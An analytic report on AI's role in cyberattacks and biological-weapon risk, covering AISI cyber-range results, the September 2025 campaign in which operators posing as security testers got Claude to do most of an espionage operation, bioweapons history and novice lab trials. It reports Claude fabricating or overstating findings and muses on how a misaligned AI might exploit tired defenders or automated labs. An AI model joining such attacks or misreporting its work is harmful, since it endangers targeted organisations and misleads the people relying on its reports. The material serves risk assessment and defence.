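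The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human supervisor did little more than deal with stuck processes. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out complex attacks that novices and fairly technical people using chatbots had failed to carry out the year before.

The follow-up used newer models, and they no longer had to work through a person who might misunderstand their advice or give up. It can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that the participants' failures were a poor guide to what AI could do without them. That matters more when estimating what a misaligned AI could achieve than when estimating what a novice with a chatbot could. The trial had measured uplift for people using the chatbots of 2025, and publicly available agents had overtaken its result before RAND published it.

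One model in the follow-up also saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to a target, much as later groups of agents did inside OpenAI. Sperisen and colleagues warn that real attackers' agents could do the same wherever an organisation has only partly cleaned up after a break-in.

The challenges were easier than real attacks in one important respect, because nobody was actively defending the target systems. AI may also be making defenders better, which testing attackers alone can't measure. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which defenders can detect and respond to attacks, but these are much more complex and expensive to run, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

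## Long attack sequences and the need for human operators

Even if AI makes every stage of an attack easy, someone still has to get from one stage to the next. In early 2026, many people thought this was what limited AI hacking. Models could help with single steps but needed people to direct them through a full attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concluded that attacks without human operators "remain limited because AI systems cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences".

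According to the review, models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the operation's progress, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. People therefore planned the attack, divided it into manageable pieces, and stepped in when the model got stuck. The review called human involvement a "bottleneck" because attackers who no longer needed it could launch attacks on a much larger scale.

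There was good evidence that AI systems were better at single hacking tasks than at whole attacks. In one leading competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, describes how models often write code or analyse a network well but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or repair their own mistakes. Nobody had reported a general-purpose AI carrying out a complete attack on a real target.

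The review also warned that most tests measured isolated skills, and that testers who failed to get a model's best performance would understate the risk. Its claim covered only attacks carried out without human operators. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", since attackers were already using AI to find weaknesses and needed less expertise than before.

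### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best real case at the time was a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and made public in November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators had persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

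Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and kept a few decisions for themselves:

- whether to go from studying a target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen credentials to reach further systems
- which data to take and keep

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

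If an operator has to spend ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle oversee 24 jobs at once. On these figures, human attention still limited the campaign, but only loosely. Anthropic inferred the 80–90% estimate of effort from the speed and pattern of requests. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so the estimate may leave out any work the operators did elsewhere.

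The campaign does not fully fit the claim about long sequences, because Claude could resume work over several days without an operator having to piece together what it had done. This was partly because the group had built software that recorded the state of the attack, split it into small tasks and passed them to separate copies of Claude. A model that loses track of a long operation can do better if a simple program keeps track for it.

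Claude's false reports were harder to fix. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The AI's false reports are better evidence that these attacks need human operators than the human approvals are. A spy agency might want a person to approve each break-in no matter how reliable the AI was, because a mistake could expose the whole operation. A misaligned AI would not need anyone's approval, but its own false reports could still mislead it.

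### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can run attacks safely, to measure whole attack sequences. The Last Ones simulates a company's network, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and the full attack takes seven steps. The attacker starts with network access in both.

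UK AISI used these ranges to compare seven models at different computing budgets. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The institute found that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and that the person running the test needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

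No model finished either range. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. The institute estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the remaining ten would take about eight hours, or roughly three times as long per step. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never got past the third.

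Each generation of models did better than the last, and a bigger budget improved performance further, although these results on their own seemed to support the claim that AI could not complete long attacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from nearly zero to about 60%.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. By then the institute was estimating that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. In May it reported results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

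| Model | Company network completed (32 steps) | Industrial system completed (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models released August 2024 to February 2026 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No figure given |

The limit described in the February review lasted about two months, at least on a weakly defended network. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, so an estimate can go out of date even when no company has released a new model.

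The institute also underestimated how quickly models would improve. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. The size of that margin is unclear because the test had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt.

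### Thirty-two steps in a row

Simple arithmetic helps to explain how a limit like this can disappear so fast. Suppose a walker has to cross a river on 32 stepping stones, and a single slip ends the attempt. If the walker lands each jump with probability p, and the jumps are independent, then

chance of crossing = p³²

The walker gets across about 3% of the time at 90% reliability per jump, and about 72% of the time at 99%. Someone who recorded only complete crossings would see almost no progress while the walker improved from 50% to 90%, and then a sudden rise. Improving reliability per jump from about 96% to about 98% doubles the number of successful crossings, from three in ten to six in ten.

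Recovering from errors can have the same effect as making fewer of them. Suppose the walker who lands 90% of jumps can climb back after a slip and retry the jump once. Now only two slips in a row end the attempt, which happens at 1% of the stones, and the chance of crossing rises from 3% to 72%. With a third try at each stone, it is about 97%. Of the three failures in the February review, the inability to recover from simple errors may therefore have mattered most. A larger token budget probably also helps by giving a model more room to try again.

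The steps on a range vary in difficulty, and a model that lacks the skill for one of them may fail there every time, however often it retries. The first version of Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck on Cooling Tower in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, not at the industrial controls. The model also has to detect each failure. If it treats its own false report of success as true, it has no reason to try again.

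So the arithmetic can't predict how often a real model will finish a range, but it does show why "no model has completed the whole sequence" is weak evidence that none will soon. The number of steps a model completed, and what stopped it, are much more informative.

### A hardened network

UK AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant any route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every attempt.

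GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took about five hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the one unsuccessful run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. UK AISI had expected the cyber range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

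The testers gave the models only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

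The models kept track of these long operations. OpenAI had already reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Its highest risk level for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and by September, OODA Loop reports, it believed Astra had reached it. The February review had said nearly the opposite about the models of its time.

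A model that can't get through a hardened range alone may still be able to help others break into a real company. Despite its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

### What the ranges leave out

A real network usually has people or software trying to stop an intruder. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty. UK AISI therefore said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

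Zero Energy added automatic protection on individual machines, but still nobody, human or AI, was there to respond to an attack. Zorz lists other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

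Some of the institute's other caveats suggest instead that the results may understate what a model could do, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. The success rate on a range is therefore neither an upper bound on what a model could do nor a forecast of how often it would succeed against a real company.

The stepping stones show why the missing defenders matter so much. If a guard hears half of the walker's slips and ends the crossing each time, a walker who lands 90% of jumps and gets one more try at each stone crosses about 16% of the time instead of 72%. The jumps are no harder, but a slip can now end the crossing before the walker tries again. An AI that succeeds by trying many things until one works would likewise lose much of its advantage against a network where defenders are watching for failed attempts.

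There is little good evidence on how large this effect is in practice. Alias Robotics, which develops automated defences, reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when its defender changed the network's settings during the attack. That range is wide, and the company is promoting its own technology. UK AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its cyber ranges, which would be a better test.

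### Attention and reaction time

AI has already reduced how much human attention attackers need. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker would lack. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and let them attack on a larger scale. If human attention had been holding these attackers back, one would expect roughly this pattern once they needed less of it, with more attacks but of familiar kinds.

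The rise came quickly. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates for months, but that no one had observed a comparable increase in attacks. The lack of a comparable increase was weak evidence of what the models could do, because it may have meant only that few criminals had yet put the necessary software together.

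Defenders also run short of attention. Testers from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) carried out simulated attacks on two organisations at the same time, one providing government services and the other running a water system. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The other team never responded, because thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones. The testers read that team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

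Reacting quickly was not enough to stop the testers, who took over the main network in both organisations and reached the systems each considered most sensitive. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the faster team contained only the initial intrusion.

The AI attacks on Zero Energy were slow compared with these times. A team that responds within 20 minutes has many chances to interrupt a 15-hour operation, but only if it notices its alarms and acts on them. For now, whether people are paying attention to the right alarm seems to matter more for defence than how fast they can react. That could change as models get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run already took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra's, and individual steps within an attack can take only seconds.

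Defenders can automate too. UK AISI and the NCSC recommend this in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which covers using AI to strengthen systems, detect and investigate threats, and respond to them. But Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that a mistake by an attacker's agent usually wastes only some computing time, whereas an automated defender that disconnects the wrong machine could take a hospital's records offline. Many organisations will want a person to approve such a step, as the spies did in 2025, and the attack continues while the defender's software waits for approval.

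A misaligned AI would have no operator to wait for, so a shortage of human attention would hamper only the security teams defending against it, whose members sleep, go on holiday and get too many alerts. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), to install security fixes within hours. Both measures reduce the number of ways in before an attack starts, so they work even when nobody is monitoring the systems.

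## Laboratory skill as a barrier: bioweapons history and expert forecasts

Nearly every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, where an AI that fails can try again within seconds. A biological attack also requires physical work with living organisms. Many specialists believe most attackers would fail at this work, no matter how much they had read or how good an AI they could consult.

Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A bread recipe can give the exact weight of flour, but it can't fully describe how the dough should feel. Similarly, biologists may say that their cells look happy without being able to explain what they are seeing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives this example in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*.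 If this kind of skill is the binding bottleneck, an AI that gives excellent written advice adds little to the danger.

### What the state programmes lacked

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), an article later expanded into a book, draws on interviews with former members of the US and Soviet bioweapons programmes, from technicians to managers. The interviews suggested that the main obstacle to making a biological weapon was knowledge. In her view, analysts had been thinking about biological weapons as they did about nuclear weapons, where getting the material is a major obstacle. Legitimate laboratories use the materials and equipment that a biological weapon requires, so analysts who looked only at those concluded that such weapons must be easy to make.

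The book compares the bioweapons programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts something as a weapon only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and even they achieved less than their spending would suggest. Former scientists from the US programme told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough, although the programme could recruit from the best universities. One Soviet institute hired leading virologists, who still took about five years to learn weapons work from experienced colleagues.

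The clearest evidence for tacit knowledge comes from attempts to move production between sites. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet factory that received extensive instructions and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years, for a total of five. This is close to a natural experiment because the staff had the instructions and samples before they had the designers' help.

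Organisation mattered as well as individual skill. A team can know how to do something that no single member fully understands, and this shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. The programmes needed stable groups, good coordination and managers who let scientists talk to one another. Secrecy worked against all of these, because covert programmes often chose people for their loyalty, kept teams apart and moved or destroyed their work when they feared an inspection.

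### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had also spent years trying to make biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, its biological attacks harmed nobody.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the cult's chemical and biological programmes through interviews and correspondence with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, explained at its launch why the chemical programme had gone better. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological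 programme had trained in virology and lacked that experience with bacteria.

The cult's structure added to its difficulties. According to the summary reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the leaders did most of the important work themselves, which protected the secret but cut them off from other members' skills. The hierarchy also gave money and authority to people who were badly placed to judge what would work. The police were remarkably slow to act, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted the programmes.

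Aum's successes had followed serious failures. Yuki and colleagues suggested that such failures "may be less a source of comfort than a warning", and did not conclude that terrorists would keep failing.

Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, calls the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme "over determined". In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous agent, and that several later obstacles would have stopped it if it had. Aum is therefore a poor case for identifying a single bottleneck. Better information alone would probably not have rescued the programme, and greater laboratory skill alone might not have either. Bleek also attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the task, and another group might make fewer mistakes.

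### Discounting the early results on AI

This history gave people a reason not to worry much about the results when researchers began testing whether chatbots could help with biological weapons. In January 2024, George Mason University (2024) summarised Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools need new expertise to solve the problems they create. The same year, a team assembled by OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary internet searches (Hiebert, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published research, found much of it speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

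People had two separate reasons for reassurance. The first was that chatbots told users little they could not find online, but this was a finding about particular models and would stop being true as models improved. The second was that attackers did not mainly lack information. If that was true, it would stay true however knowledgeable models became, so the case for reassurance increasingly depended on it.

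The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that governments and companies keep key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse, so outsiders had little means of checking it. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also named the role of tacit knowledge among the things that make AI's effect on biological risk hard to measure. Written exams are poorly suited to testing a skill that people can't write down.

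### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments of AI models have underestimated the danger by assuming that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains their argument. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can't easily articulate, so anything someone puts into words is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities and argue that a model could describe each of them.

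Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who built a bomb in 2011 using information from the internet. Breivik had no formal scientific training but got through a long series of technical stages by persisting and learning from mistakes. They consider this work more complex than the laboratory operations biologists use with animal viruses. They also asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on a demanding virology procedure, and judged it accurate.

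Breivik's case is weaker evidence about biology than about chemistry, where Aum succeeded too. His manifesto also recommended biological weapons, but Bleek writes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any, and he may never have tried. The exchanges with the three models show that they could write correct instructions, but not whether a beginner could carry them out.

Brent and McKelvey also raise an objection that seems stronger, which is that the usual tests overlook how much AI could help people who already have skills. The need for laboratory experience does not stop someone who already has it, and that person might lack exactly what a model can provide, such as a plan or advice about an unfamiliar step.

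In her article on de-skilling, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the claim that AI can supply tacit knowledge, without naming the RAND paper. She thinks analysts have defined the term too narrowly, as laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some tacit knowledge is unconscious, and people pass it on without noticing while working side by side for long periods. A novice also can't tell when an AI's advice is wrong, and even correct advice has to be adapted to local equipment and conditions. She adds that most assessments look only at the first stage, designing or obtaining an agent, although a weapon requires several more stages that each need different skills.

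Part of this answer will weaken with time, because a novice's inability to spot bad advice matters less as models make fewer mistakes. The answer's other points don't depend on the quality of the advice, and Brent and McKelvey's definition doesn't refute them. If models can express much of what experts used to leave unsaid, less knowledge is tacit, but the remainder could still determine whether an experiment works.

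The Soviet factory doesn't settle the matter in her favour either. Its staff had documents, which can't answer questions. An AI model that responds to each failure with a new suggestion falls somewhere between a manual and a visiting colleague. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, believes that language models can already help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge". Researchers can find out how closely a model resembles the visiting colleague only by putting people in a laboratory, as later randomised trials did.

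### How much five programmes can show

Three of the five programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book failed to produce a weapon by her definition. Those are very few cases from which to infer that success is nearly impossible. If each of the three had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would still fail about 30% of the time.

Each failure also had several causes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames Iraq's failure on violent political interference, unqualified staff, interruptions, secrecy and poor organisation. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of her book with her response, Alexander Montgomery writes that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it is a wonder it produced anything useful. He therefore considers it a poor test of whether genetic engineering could lead to new weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied to another reviewer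 that many factors act together to produce success or failure, and that it would be a mistake to focus on one. People who cite her work to show that laboratory skill is the one binding bottleneck are therefore making a simpler claim than hers.

The same reviewer, Jacques Hymans, questioned what counted as failure. South Africa's programme did supply the assassination weapons it was asked for. In 1979, years before the Soviet programme had what the book would call a finished weapon, an accidental release from one of its facilities could have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that neither an accident nor an agent alone is a weapon. Her definition suits a history of weapons programmes, but Hymans's objection matters more for an estimate of possible harm, because an army's difficulty in meeting its own requirements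 is weak evidence about attackers who have no such requirements.

Today's attackers may also differ from Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that Aum was the only terrorist group she studied and that it worked more like a state than most terrorist groups, with ample money and a stable base. A group on the run would find the work harder, while a few trained biologists might find it easier. Philip Egert, another reviewer, suggests that most terrorists will prefer simple weapons that they know will work. If so, biological attacks are rare partly because few people have seriously tried them.

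Techniques have changed as well. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, asked whether the argument would still hold given the powerful gene-editing tools that scientists published as the book was nearing completion. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that people have expected each new technology since the 1980s to remove the need for expertise, and she thinks the evidence has not supported them. That is a reasonable basis for doubting the next prediction, but past false alarms can't establish that no technology will ever remove that need. She had herself warned that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another" when arguing against leaving would-be weapon makers alone.

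### When the planner is an AI

All of this history concerns people trying to acquire a skill. A misaligned AI would have no hands, so it would depend on people or machines for every physical step.

An AI that relied on people would not have to teach beginners, because it could look for people who already had the skill. The limit would then be whether they were willing to do the work. The AI could also keep complete records and share them among its copies, which would prevent some of the losses that human programmes suffer when staff leave, but unwritten knowledge would still stay with the people in the laboratory. Secrecy would hurt an AI's project much as it hurt the covert programmes. People who did not know the purpose of their work could not easily notice that two parts of it failed to fit together, and telling them the purpose would risk exposure.

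Automated laboratories would change the problem more. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes biological workflows as "increasingly automated". In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Kathleen Vogel, who studies weapons programmes, points out that AI systems work with information that people can quantify or codify. She was writing about detecting weapons programmes, but the observation applies here too. A robot needs explicit instructions, so engineers who automate a procedure have to replace the technician's feel for it with measurements and settings. An AI can then use the procedure without being taught the skill.

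Laboratory automation works best for routine procedures. Unfamiliar ones still go wrong in ways that the installed sensors don't detect, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a process must be adapted to each new site applies to machines as well as people. But automation could lower the barrier even if she is right that much laboratory skill can never be put into words. What an AI could do would then depend more on who is allowed to use automated laboratories and how carefully their operators check the work.

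### The 2025 forecasts

The historical cases can't yield a probability, so Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate one. Their study for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

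The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and for several safeguards. These are the median experts' answers in four cases:

| What the experts were told to assume | Estimated risk per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
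| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The fivefold increase in the second row suggests that the median expert did not regard hands-on skill as a firm barrier. These experts thought a high score on the test would matter a great deal, even though the test involves no laboratory work and measures only how well someone can diagnose problems in virology experiments.

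The last row also helps identify bottlenecks, because the safeguards would not make laboratory work any harder. They are protections that stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts evidently thought that restricting advice and materials could replace most of the protection lost with the skill barrier. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the measures they considered also included keeping the weights of leading models private. This protection is incomplete because developers already publish the weights of some very capable models.

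Most participants expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably reached a second capability in the survey too. Leading models have since scored far above expert virologists on the troubleshooting test.

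The experts might not now put the risk at 1.5% a year, even though the condition attached to that figure has come true. Someone who sees a model pass a test five years early could decide that the world is more dangerous than they thought, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger. The forecast may also reflect a belief that if AI passed the test early, it would be advancing quickly in every other respect too, so the whole increase can't be attributed to troubleshooting skill.

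These estimates are uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up survey of 77 forecasters and experts by Parry, Williams and colleagues, again found a median of 0.3%, this time for a slightly broader kind of outbreak. But a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

This time the respondents erred in the opposite direction, greatly overestimating how much the models of mid-2025 would help novices in a randomised laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%. The virologists had overestimated the novices the most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had found something similar when she interviewed former weapons scientists. They told her at first that a terrorist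 group could easily do their old work, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through it stage by stage.

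## Laboratory skill as a barrier: trials with novices

The first experiments on whether AI could help people make biological weapons involved no laboratory work. In a red-team exercise that RAND published in 2024, 36 people playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Plans scored slightly lower with one of the two models RAND tested and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

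In a study the same year, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but chance could explain differences of that size. Neither test showed whether the participants could have carried out what they wrote.

Written tests remained the norm for some time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table comparing seven AI developers, lists only Anthropic as having run a trial of how much its model helped people. In that trial, groups of eight to ten had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

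### Two laboratory pilots

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the few early public tests in a real biology laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no experience of such work to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

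With groups this small, luck could easily produce that difference. If four of the ten were going to succeed whatever tools they had, dividing the volunteers at random would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five volunteers in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but it describes only one further success, which would bring that total to two.

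Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy for this purpose, since people without AI could mostly do it. Their notes on how people used the AI may be more useful than the scores. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed not to make this error, but volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

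Anthropic had the same difficulty in a small laboratory study. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone, "including the internet-only group, did surprisingly well", according to an extract in AI for Less Suffering, an online database of evidence about AI. When most people can do a task without AI, AI can't help much.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

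The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site chose low-risk materials for the tasks. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had safety training and an equipped laboratory, but the researchers gave them only goals, not instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models' safety filters were off. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

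The main question was how many people would complete all three "core" tasks.

| Task | Success with internet and AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure but better on four of the five separate tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. For the core tasks the P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time.

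The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the others, a statistically significant difference. But this is only moderate evidence, because it is one positive result among many comparisons.

More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture without AI or a teacher, which also surprised the researchers. People traditionally learn this work from a mentor, by watching and practising, and it includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of the skill that a written manual can't convey may be fairly easy to pick up from a video.

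### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site warns in its summary of the trial that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

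The trial is much more informative about how hard the work was than about how much AI helped. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median predictions for this trial were that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed. The predicted ratio between the groups, a little over two, lies within the trial's confidence interval, so the trial can't show that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies the chance of success.

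The median virologist had predicted 30% without AI and 40% with it. Forecasters with strong track records came closest, predicting 8% and 16%.

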